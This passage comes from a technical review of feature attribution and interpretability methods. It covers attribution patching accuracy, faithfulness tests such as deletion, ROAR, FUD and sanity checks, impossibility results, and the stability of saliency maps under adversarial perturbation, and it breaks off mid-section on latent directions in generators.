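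Errors in gradient estimates can also recur across prompts. Zhang and colleagues measured the effects of some attention heads on 50 prompts, then used the average errors to correct the heads' estimated average effects on 100 new prompts. The correction lowered the error by 75% to 79% for factual recall on two Qwen models, but raised it by 52% for name-swapping on Qwen2.5-7B. They had measured heads mainly on prompts where the estimates were large, and the errors may differ on other prompts.

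### Robot and image generators

The accuracy of attribution patching can differ greatly even between models that do the same job, so it needs to be checked in each model. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested two more robot models that follow written instructions. They altered the instruction, for example from "left" to "right", and patched the attention output in each layer of the part that generates movements. The target score was the error between the predicted movement and a recorded demonstration. The correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.95 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 in π0.5. When the instruction reversed a direction, the estimates for several layers of π0.5 were close to zero or slightly positive, while the measured effects were clearly negative. Leaving out these reversals raised the correlation for π0.5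 only to 0.10.

In an image generator, the first difficulty is finding a target score for a detail such as a door's colour early in the process, when the image is still mostly noise. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model to answer questions about the finished image from the internal activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. For two prompts that differ only in whether the door is red or blue, the target score is the log-probability of the answer "red" minus that of "blue". Computing the gradient requires differentiating through only the language model and one denoising step, not the rest of the sampler.

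Yamamoto and colleagues generated both images from the same noise and scored 1,375 components, including MLPs and each attention head's separate contributions through image and text tokens. A component's score is the difference between its outputs in the two runs, multiplied by a gradient averaged over 32 points between the two inputs. They computed the scores at step 6 of 28. To test the scores, they replaced the top components' outputs in one run with those from the other at every step. An AI judge then decided whether the attribute had switched. The table shows the percentage of successful swaps, averaged over five attributes.

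| How the components were chosen | Top 4 | Top 8 | Top 16 | Top 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at random | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 12.5 |
| scores from a model that views the partly denoised image | 32.5 | 38.8 | 58.8 | 60.0 |
| scores from the model that reads activations | 56.2 | 65.0 | 81.2 | 86.3 |

Swapping four components, 0.3% of the total, switched the attribute more than half the time. This shows that the highest-ranked components matter as a group, but not how close any single estimate is to the measured effect. These components may also carry more than the chosen attribute. The MLP in the first block scored high for every attribute, and it works directly on the incoming noisy image, so swapping it could bring over much of the other picture. A stricter test would try to change the door's colour by swapping the components that scored highest for a different attribute, such as wetness. Yamamoto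 and colleagues tested only one image generator and did not check the AI judge's decisions against human ones.

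## Do the scores show what the model relies on?

Researchers don't agree on what should replace a removed pixel or word, so tests of input attributions are more indirect than activation patching. They remove the highest-scoring features to see how the output changes, scramble the model's weights to see whether the attribution map changes, or build a network by hand so that they know which features it uses.

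### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test removes features in order of their attribution scores, highest first, and records the target score after each step. If the attribution scores are faithful, the target score should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the features in the same order, so a large area is good. Many comparisons in earlier sections used one of these tests or a close variant.

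Both tests use only the order of the scores. Scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 get the same result as scores of 100, 2 and 1, so incomplete scores can pass, as those for OLMoE did. Different rankings can also get the same result. For the capped sum min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1), the output stays at 1 after the first removal and drops to 0 after the second, whichever feature is removed first.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness apply the same idea to a set of features, usually the top-scoring words of a text. Comprehensiveness measures how much removing those words changes the output, and sufficiency measures how well those words alone preserve it. In the capped sum, x1 is fully sufficient, but removing it changes nothing because x2 keeps the output at 1. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 1), removing x1 lowers the output from 1 to 0, but x1 alone also gives 0. A set of features can therefore do well on one measure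 and badly on the other even when the scores are correct.

### Inputs unlike the training data

All these tests must replace the removed features with something. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes black cats from white ones. Setting pixels to zero makes them black, so "deleting" part of a black cat may strengthen the evidence for "black cat". A photograph that is half blacked out is also unlike anything in the training data, so training did little to determine how the model responds to it. If the model's confidence falls, the cause may be the missing feature or the strangeness of the image.

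Perturbation methods have the same problem, so a test can support a method's scores even when they don't show what the model relies on. Suppose a model loses confidence whenever a black square covers the middle of a photograph, whatever was there before. Occlusion with black squares will give the middle a high score, and a deletion test that paints pixels black will appear to confirm that score, even if the model used nothing in the middle of the original photograph.

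### A network with a known answer

To find out how badly unfamiliar inputs distort the tests, researchers need a model whose relevant features they know. Training a network on synthetic images does not guarantee this, because the network may learn to use only some of the features that determine the labels. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with informative objects in the centre and at the edge. The network labelled every training image correctly but used only the objects at the edge.

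They therefore set the weights by hand. Their main network receives an image with patches of several colours on a dark grey background, and it names the patch colour that covers the most pixels. It recognises an exact brightness value with a building block made of ReLUs:

S_i(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

For whole numbers, S_i(x) is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. The difference S₄(x) − S₅(x) is therefore 1 only when x is 5. Three such detectors, one each for red, green and blue, identify one colour, and later layers count its pixels. Every patch pixel matters equally, pixels of other patch colours count against the target colour, and background pixels have no effect.

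Zhang and colleagues compared each map with this known answer. They measured precision, the share of the total attribution that falls on relevant pixels, and recall, which is high when the relevant pixels receive high scores. A method passed if its F1 score, which combines the two, reached 0.5.

- Integrated Gradients and occlusion passed when the baseline was the true background colour, with a value of 20 in each channel, but failed with pure black. Against a black baseline, the background pixels also differ from the baseline, so they can receive credit.
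- LIME passed with patches from SAM, a recent segmentation program, but failed with those from an older program.
- DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often got their signs wrong.
- Grad-CAM passed for features that support the target, after the researchers blurred the known answer to match its coarse maps.

A method that fails this test does not work on every network of this kind. Passing is weaker evidence, because the network is unusual. Each colour detector responds only within one brightness level of its colour and is flat everywhere else, whereas the responses of trained networks probably change more gradually.

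Zhang and colleagues also used the same network to evaluate three tests of attribution methods. They made a second version of the network in which any unfamiliar colour disturbs the pixel counts. They then ranked the attribution methods with each test and compared each ranking with the one from the known answer. The third test, Sensitivity-n, hides random sets of n features and checks whether the change in output matches the sum of their scores. The table shows the rank correlations.

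| | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| network ignores unfamiliar colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| unfamiliar colours disturb the output | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Insertion became almost useless for identifying the best method. It was not very good at this before, so unfamiliar inputs explain only part of the disagreement.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019. The researcher replaces the top-scoring pixels in every training and test image with a constant value, trains a new model on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new model was trained on images altered in the same way, a drop in accuracy should reflect lost information rather than unfamiliar inputs.

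However, ROAR measures the accuracy of a new model rather than the original. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and the original model uses only the first. Removing that pixel takes away all of the original model's evidence, but the new model can learn to use the second, so its accuracy stays the same and a correct attribution looks wrong. The new model can also learn to classify images by the shape of the missing pixels, which form the outline of a bird if the map outlines one. ROAR is also slow, because each combination of method and amount of removal needs its own training run.

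### Filling the gap with a generative model

Zhu and colleagues keep the original model and make the altered images more realistic instead. Their test, FUD, works as follows:

1. Keep the pixels with the highest attribution scores and replace the rest with noise.
2. Let a diffusion model denoise the image, resetting the kept pixels to their original values after every step.
3. In the last 5% of the steps, also use the classifier's gradient to push the new pixels away from the class in question.
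4. Record the classifier's confidence in that class, and repeat with fewer pixels kept.

A method gets a high FUD score if confidence falls slowly as the pixels it rates as unimportant are removed. The third step is needed because a diffusion model given a cat's ears may fill in the rest of the cat, which would restore the evidence. This step comes late because the classifier's gradient is unreliable while the image is still mostly noise.

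Zhu and colleagues measured realism with a program that tries to distinguish altered images from real ones. A score of 0.5 means it does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. On a ResNet-50 classifier, the program scored 0.90 for images from insertion and deletion and 0.69 for those from FUD. On a vision transformer, the scores were 0.88 and 0.65. FUD's images are therefore more realistic but still detectable, and an earlier alternative called ROAD did almost as well on ResNet-50, with a score of 0.71. Confidence also fell more steadily under FUD. For Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50, the steadiness score rose from 0.22 to 0.69, where 1 means confidence drops at every step. FUD takes about 4 seconds per image with 100 denoising steps.

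FUD changes the ranking of methods considerably. The table shows the ranks of six of the eleven methods that Zhu and colleagues compared. ISA, AGI and BIG are related to Integrated Gradients but replace its fixed baseline with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change the model's answer.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | FUD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISA | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| AGI | 4 | 5 | 2 |
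| BIG | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| plain gradient | 10 | 6 | 5 |

Across all eleven methods, the rank correlation between published scores is −0.02 for FUD and insertion, 0.23 for FUD and deletion, and −0.05 for insertion and deletion. The choice of test therefore largely determines which method ranks first. Zhu and colleagues consider FUD's ranking more trustworthy, but a smooth curve does not prove that the ranking is right, and they did not check it against a model with a known answer.

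Realistic filling also changes what the test measures. In the earlier example, the model outputs x1 and ignores x2, and the two are always equal in the data. If the test removes x1 and keeps x2 = 1, a realistic fill restores x1 = 1 and the output stays the same, although the model depends entirely on x1. Filling with a fixed value would reveal the dependence, but only by giving the model an input that never occurs. FUD's third step works against such restoration, but because it follows the classifier's gradient, it risks lowering the classifier's confidence through changes that a person would hardly notice. Zhu and colleagues cite such adversarial effects as one reason not to run the test in the other direction, keeping only the unimportant pixels.

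Another remedy is to train the model on text with gaps. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that Steerling-8B, the masked-diffusion model from an earlier section, learned to reconstruct text in which a mask token had replaced some of the words. In that training, the mask token meant "no information here", so researchers can remove a word by masking it, without choosing a filler. This only works for models trained this way.

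### Comparing methods on equal amounts of text

Some tests for language models use attribution scores as probabilities. A word with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying in the text, and otherwise a vector of zeros replaces its embedding. The test repeats this random process and measures how much the model's predictions change. Huang and Chan noticed that such tests favour methods with high average scores, because more of the text is kept. The table shows their results for sufficiency on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B.

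| Method | Average words kept | Sufficiency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores came second of the eight methods in this comparison because they kept the most words. To correct for this, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.25 keep 53% of a two-word text on average. Their square roots, 0.9 and 0.5, keep 70%. The ranking of the words by score stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the comparison for shares from 5% to 95% and measure the area under the resulting curve.

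The correction almost reversed the ranking on film reviews. Attention and Value Zeroing, previously the two worst methods, took the top two places on both Llama and Mistral, and random scores came last. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, fell from first to third on one model and fifth on the other. Averaged over five datasets, random scores were again last on both models, and Grad-ELLM was seventh of nine. The top seven methods were within 0.02 of one another, so no method was clearly best.

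The corrected comprehensiveness test gave a different result. Grad-ELLM had the best average on both models, but random scores beat three methods on one model and two on the other. In general, the methods beat random scores only when the expected share was above one half. Huang and Chan cannot tell whether this is because the model needs context to do the task or because the methods rank the top words in the wrong order. Their corrected test also still feeds the model vectors of zeros, so the altered inputs remain unfamiliar.

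### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that leave the input intact. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compares the new maps with the original. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compares its maps with those from a network trained on the true labels. If a map stays the same, it cannot explain anything the model learned.

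The tests covered an ImageNet classifier and small networks for digits and clothing. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as they should. Guided backpropagation, which blocks negative signals as it passes them back through the network, gave almost the same map even after every layer had been randomized. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model.

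Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the rank correlation between absolute scores remained high. But with the signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. The outline remained because both methods multiply by the input. Black pixels always score 0, so for a white digit on a black background, even random slopes produce a map in the shape of the digit.

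*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) examines why methods fail the sanity checks. It reports that Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT scores do change when the model's weights are randomized, provided the final multiplication by the input, or by its difference from the baseline, is left out. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) instead modifies gradient times input, and its maps lose the outline of a digit when the network has been trained on shuffled labels.

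*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions the choice of images in the tests. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both highlight the object because there is nothing else to highlight. The researchers therefore used pictures with several objects, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation also passed on these pictures. Its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from those of a random network. The researchers accept the principle behind the tests but see no reason in these results to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation.

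Failing a sanity check can rule out a method for a given task, but passing doesn't show that the method's map is correct. For example, a method that drew random dots, seeding its random number generator with the network's weights, would pass easily because its map would change whenever the weights did.

### What complete and linear methods cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies faithfulness through the conclusions people draw from scores. The paper cites a study of clinical trials whose researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured benefit. Its theorem concerns conclusions of this kind, about how the output would respond if one feature changed within a given distance of its current value.

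It applies to methods that are both complete and linear. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. Suppose a user sees only the scores and must decide whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. Let a be the probability of recognising a rising model, for the rising model on which the user does worst, and let b be the same for falling models. Then

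a + b ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves a = b = 0.5. The result assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range in question, and that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

Three single-feature models show why the theorem holds. The input is 1, the baseline is 0, and the user cares about values between 0.8 and 1.2.

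| Model | Near the input | Output at 1 | Output at 0 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | rises with slope 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | falls with slope −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | rises with slope 1 | 1 | 5 | −4 |

Completeness fixes the score at the difference between the two outputs. Model B's output rises to 1.2 before the input reaches the user's range and then falls, so B gets the same score as A but behaves in the opposite way within the range. Models A and C are identical within the range but have very different scores. In both cases, the behaviour between the baseline and the range determines the score without affecting the answer. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

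The theorem covers the worst case, so it does not imply that Integrated Gradients misleads on every model or that all attribution methods are no better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient, which is not complete, reliably detects whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change. Complete methods still divide a change in output among the inputs, as they were designed to. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate result about ranking correlated features.

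A worst case might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For models of the form a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and with suitable baselines, the score and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of the models. In experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, they asked whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They found the true answers by running the model on inputs with that feature changed by up to 10% of its range.

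SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to chance. The image tests concerned single pixels, so they are weaker evidence of whether a map finds the right region.

The theorem does not limit what a user could learn by assuming more about the model or using other methods. Running the model repeatedly always works if the output cannot change too fast as the input changes. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the models that respond to it, without false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and they consider finding an efficient method with similar guarantees an open problem.

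### Do a classifier's gradients describe its decision?

Even an exact gradient may describe something other than the classifier's decision. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start from the fact that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Suppose a classifier computes the logits

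cat = 2 · x1

dog = 0

The gradient of the cat logit is (2, 0). Adding 5 · x2 to both logits leaves every probability unchanged, but the gradient becomes (2, 5). x2 now ranks first in the map, although it has no influence on the choice between cat and dog. Adding a more complicated function to both logits could produce almost any map.

In practice, the gradients of trained classifiers tend to highlight the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because the logits can also serve as a model of the images themselves, in which an image x of class i has a probability density proportional to exp(fᵢ(x)). Applying Bayes' rule to these densities gives the usual softmax probabilities. On this reading, the gradient of the cat logit points towards images that are more typical of cats. It may highlight whiskers because cats have whiskers, whether or not the classifier uses them to distinguish cats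 from dogs.

To test this, Srinivas and Fleuret trained four versions of a network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The first was ordinary. The second had an extra training term, called score matching, that makes the implied density fit the images better. The third had a term that makes the fit worse, and the fourth had a penalty on large gradients. To check the densities, they started from random inputs, followed each network's gradients uphill and tested whether a separate classifier could recognise the results.

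| Network | Accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| better density | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| worse density | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| gradient penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |

They then replaced the pixels that each network's gradients ranked lowest with the average colour and measured the loss of accuracy. The network with the better density and the one with the gradient penalty lost the least accuracy, and the one with the worse density lost the most. Because the first two might only be better at tolerating altered images, the researchers then used the gradients of all four networks to choose which pixels to replace for the ordinary network. The gradients from the better-density and gradient-penalty networks identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did.

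Another network's gradients are unlikely to reveal more about a network's decision than its own gradients do, so the test probably measures mainly how well the gradients locate the object. That fits the density explanation. But by the recognition measure, the gradient penalty worked at least as well as score matching without explicit training on the density, so smoother gradients could account for some of the improvement. Srinivas and Fleuret call density alignment a possible cause and leave open why ordinary training would produce it.

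The argument also affects the deletion test. If the test records a logit, the change after removing pixels equals the log of the ratio of the altered image's implied density to the original's. The test then measures how typical the altered image is of the class, rather than whether the classifier would still choose that class. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend recording probabilities or accuracy instead. Another solution is to explain the difference between two logits, as in the earlier comparison of a wrong word with its correct alternative.

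## How stable are the scores?

An attribution map can change when the input changes slightly, when the method draws different random samples, or when the user picks another baseline, noise level or method. Taking more samples reduces only the random error. The other changes may reflect how the model behaves, or may occur because the new map measures something different about it.

### Changing the map but not the prediction

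Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for images that look the same to a person and get the same label from the network, but have a very different saliency map. One version of their search works as follows:

1. Compute the map of a photograph and note its highest-scoring pixels.
2. Compute how the share of the total score that falls on those pixels would respond to a small change in each image value.
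3. Move every value a small step in the direction that lowers this share, keeping it within 8 of its original on a scale of 0 to 255.
4. Repeat this 300 times and keep the image with the lowest share among those that still get the original label.

The second step differentiates a gradient, whose derivative in a ReLU network is zero almost everywhere. The attack therefore replaces each ReLU with softplus, ln(1 + exp(βx))/β, a smooth curve that approaches the ReLU as β grows. Ghorbani and colleagues then tested the altered images on the original network.

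The attacks worked on plain gradients, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, though Integrated Gradients was the hardest to manipulate. In a photograph of a trailer truck, one attack moved the map's focus to a cloud above the truck. Even random changes, which added 8 to or subtracted 8 from each pixel value, replaced more than 70% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels, on average over 512 ImageNet photographs. That figure exaggerates the visible change, because random noise mostly preserved the overall shape of the map.

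Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, let the attacker choose the new map. Their search minimises

‖new map − target map‖² + γ · ‖new output − old output‖²

where γ sets how strongly the search protects the output. With this method they gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat. They tested six attribution methods on 100 images each. Every image kept its classification, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

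### Why curvature matters

A function of two features shows how the output can stay the same while the slopes change:

f(x1, x2) = x1 + 0.02 · sin(100 · x2)

At (0.5, 0) the output is 0.5 and the slopes in x1 and x2 are 1 and 2, so x2 ranks first. At (0.48, 0.0157) the output is still 0.5, but the slopes are 1 and 0, so x1 ranks first. Neither feature changed by more than 0.02. The slope in x2 changed so much because the curve bends sharply, with a second derivative of up to 200.

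For any smooth model, a small change δ in the input changes the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian. A linear model has no curvature, so its gradient never changes. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that having many inputs makes deep networks more vulnerable to small changes. If a unit's weight vector has length 1 and 150,528 equal entries, increasing every input by ε changes the unit's weighted sum by 388ε. Changes too small to see can therefore add up to a large change inside the network.

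Dombrowski and colleagues explain the effect geometrically. Inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, moving a short distance along it changes the gradient's direction a lot. They prove that in a softplus network, the direction changes by at most β · C times the distance moved along the surface, where C depends on the weights, so a smaller β gives a tighter limit.

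One remedy for manipulated images is to compute the map with softplus units and a β of about 1, but still use the original network for the prediction. This recovered the images' original maps, and it is much faster than SmoothGrad because it needs no noisy copies. However, the map then describes a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction.

### What Gaussian smoothing guarantees

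The blurred model f_σ, whose gradient SmoothGrad estimates, has limited curvature even if the original model has kinks or jumps. Differentiating its Gaussian weights twice, instead of once as in the random-direction formula, gives the second derivative of f_σ along any direction v of length 1:

E[f(x + σu) · (t² − 1)] / σ²

Here t = v · u is a Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the output always lies between −F and F, the average is at most F · E|t² − 1| in size, and E|t² − 1| is at most E[t²] + 1 = 2. The curvature is therefore at most 2F/σ² in every direction, which also limits how fast the gradient can change between two inputs x and y:

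‖∇f_σ(x) − ∇f_σ(y)‖ ≤ (2F/σ²) · ‖x − y‖

Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, prove this bound. Doubling the noise cuts it to a quarter.

The guarantee is weak for photographs. For a probability, F is 1, and noise of 0.15 on pixel values from 0 to 1 limits the change in the blurred gradient to 89 per unit of distance. An attack that changes each of 150,528 values by 8/255 moves the image a distance of about 12, so the bound allows the gradient to change by more than 1,000. The bound is not useful for an attack of this size, because a blurred gradient is never longer than about 5.3 and two of them can never differ by more than about 10.6.

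Smoothing also makes the scores less local, as it did for the fast ripple earlier. With noise of 0.1, the example function's smoothed slopes are 1 in x1 and nearly 0 in x2 at both inputs, so the two maps agree but no longer show the steep slope in x2 at (0.5, 0).

Wang and colleagues tested smoothing by attacking maps with changes of up to 2, 4, 8 and 16 to each pixel value. They then computed the cosine distance between the old and new maps, which is 0 if the maps point in the same direction. For an ImageNet network, the average distance was 0.31 for gradient times input, 0.25 for Integrated Gradients and 0.16 for SmoothGrad multiplied by the input. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the averages were 0.23, 0.20 and 0.21, in the same order, so smoothing made little difference.

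### Training for smoother models

Wang and colleagues also trained networks to have less curvature, using Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR), which penalises the largest curvature of the training loss. The table compares SSR on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause mistakes, and with IG-NORM, which penalises changes in the Integrated Gradients scores. The numbers are average cosine distances after the same attack, so lower is better.

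| Training | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| SSR | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| adversarial | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| IG-NORM | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

IG-NORM gave by far the most stable maps, but its network classified only 49.5% of the training images correctly, compared with 81.2% for SSR and 82.9% for adversarial training. A model that always gave the same output would have perfectly stable maps. SSR also trades accuracy for stability, since tripling its penalty lowered training accuracy from 81% to 62%. SSR's formula treats the network as linear around each image, so it does not directly measure the jumps in a ReLU network's gradient.

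*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that weight decay, softplus units and a penalty on the size of the Hessian each make gradient maps more stable. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) instead trains the model to widen the gaps between feature scores. Small changes can easily reverse the order of scores of 0.50 and 0.49, but not of 0.6 and 0.3.

### Random sampling

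With n noisy copies, the standard error of a SmoothGrad score is

s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the feature's slope across the copies. Halving the error takes four times as many copies, and reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

For the capped sum min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1) with noise of 0.5, each slope is 1 in about 8% of copies and 0 in the rest, so s is 0.27. With 50 copies, the standard error is 0.038, almost half the true score of 0.08, and about one run in 60 gives a score of exactly 0. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the score takes about 1,200 copies. The two features still tie in every run because their slopes are equal in every copy. Judging a ranking therefore requires the standard error of the difference between two scores.

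Quadrupling the number of random masks also roughly halves the standard error. Suppose each of N masks hides a given pixel with probability one half, and the outputs have a standard deviation of s both when the pixel is hidden and when it is shown. The difference between the two average outputs then has a standard error of about 2s/√N. If s is 0.2, the standard error is 0.0063 with 4,000 masks and 0.0032 with 16,000. A pixel that changes the average output by only 0.005 would be hard to detect with 4,000 masks.

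### Changing the settings or the method

Changing the baseline or noise level can reverse a ranking even when there is no sampling error, as earlier examples showed. Switching methods often changes several such choices at once.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists looked for differences in the top features, their order and their signs. All but one thought raw values from different methods could not be compared.

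The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on two tabular datasets, news texts and photographs. They increased the number of samples until the scores settled, or used far more samples than usual, so sampling error probably explains little of the disagreement between methods.

On the tabular data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Much of this disagreement is expected, because the first pair measures slopes and the second measures shares. For news texts, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

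On photographs, the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 across pixels, while the correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP was 0.90 across larger image regions. Scoring regions instead of pixels may have raised the second correlation, but LIME and KernelSHAP are also more alike than the other two methods, since both fit a linear model to masked images.

Krishna and colleagues also showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave were about a method's theory or publication date, and another third were about how well the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky when the goal is to discover that a model relies on something unexpected. Of 14 participants who had met such conflicts at work, only two used a measure such as faithfulness to resolve them.

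### Circuits found by attribution

Researchers also use attribution patching to find circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. They score each connection on many pairs of prompts, average its scores and keep the connections with the highest averages. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) studied how much the resulting circuits vary.

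In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection, measured by patching, varied across prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. For the first-order gradient estimate, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. If the two are equal, the gradient estimate requires four times as many prompts as exact patching to reach the same relative precision. Using more prompts does not remove the gradient estimate's systematic error.

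Méloux and colleagues next rebuilt circuits with EAP-IG, which averages gradients along a path. They used 100 bootstrap datasets, each drawn at random from the original prompts with repeats allowed. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number in either. The index averaged 0.56 over three models and three tasks. At that overlap, two circuits of 20 connections share about 14. When the prompts were paraphrased, the average was 0.80, but it excludes one of the tasks, so the two averages are not fully comparable.

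Settings mattered at least as much. For one task in a small Llama model, six of seven configurations produced circuits that disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts. The six circuits had between 10 and 28 connections, and one had an overlap of only 0.09 with the most typical circuit. Their error rates are too similar to justify preferring one circuit to another.

The results of the test used to compare circuits depend on its settings. The test replaces the signals outside a circuit and measures how well the circuit still reproduces the model's output. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang et al., 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits for Greater-Than, a task in which a model completes a year. When the replacements came from other prompts, the test gave the higher score to the circuit that did worse on new prompts in 4.4% of pairs. When the replacements were zeros,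 it did so in 53.4% of pairs. The paper also used replacements from other prompts to measure performance on new prompts, which favours that version of the test.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures how consistent the top-scoring units are across prompts, using six tasks and five models. It defines a task's circuit as the units that score in the top 10% for at least half of the prompts. Under EAP-IG, the circuit typically covered 89% of a single prompt's top units when the units were attention heads and MLP blocks, but only 4% when they were single neurons.

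The circuits of heads and blocks were stable partly because many of the same MLP blocks scored highly on every task. Removing one task's circuit hurt accuracy on another task almost as much as removing that task's own circuit. The choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23.

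### Is the method unstable, or the model?

Nielsen and colleagues say it is crucial that attributions change little when a small change to the input doesn't affect the model's decision. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the plain gradient is correct at both the original and the altered image, and that the network itself is fragile. If the model's gradient changes between the two images, an accurate gradient map has to change too.

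Measuring how the output changes can show which is the case. In the sine example, raising x2 by 0.005 increases the output by 0.0096 from the first input and lowers it by 0.0024 from the second, so the model does respond differently to small changes at the two inputs. Raising x2 by 0.5 changes the output by less than 0.006 from either input, while the same increase in x1 adds 0.5. The model is stable for changes of that size, and the plain gradient is the wrong tool for studying them.

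If a method's scores vary while the quantity it estimates stays the same, the variation comes from the method. Running it on the same input with different random seeds shows the sampling error. Comparing its scores with exact patching on a few prompts shows how much variation a gradient estimate adds. Changing the baseline changes the quantity being estimated, so scores from two baselines can differ without either being wrong.

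Sarpong and Commey argue that researchers should report the assumptions behind their scores, including the reference, the path and how the method perturbs the input. A careful report also includes the target score, number of samples and standard errors, along with results from repeating the analysis with another reasonable baseline and with slightly noisy copies of the input. For circuits, Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average overlap of at least 0.8 across 100 or more bootstrap datasets. If two features swap places in any of these checks, the report should not rank one above the other.

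## How are directions of change found in a generator's latent space?

Derivatives can help explain an image, and they can also show how a generator could change it. Changing certain combinations of latent coordinates turns a face to one side or lightens its hair. Researchers call such a combination a latent direction, and they often look for these directions without choosing an attribute first. They compute which directions change the image most, then move along each one to see how the image changes.

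### The directions that change the output most

Suppose a generator draws a room that is two pixels wide. Its two latent coordinates set the brightness of a lamp on the left and a lamp on the right:

left pixel = 3 · z1 + z2

right pixel = z1 + 3 · z2

The Jacobian is

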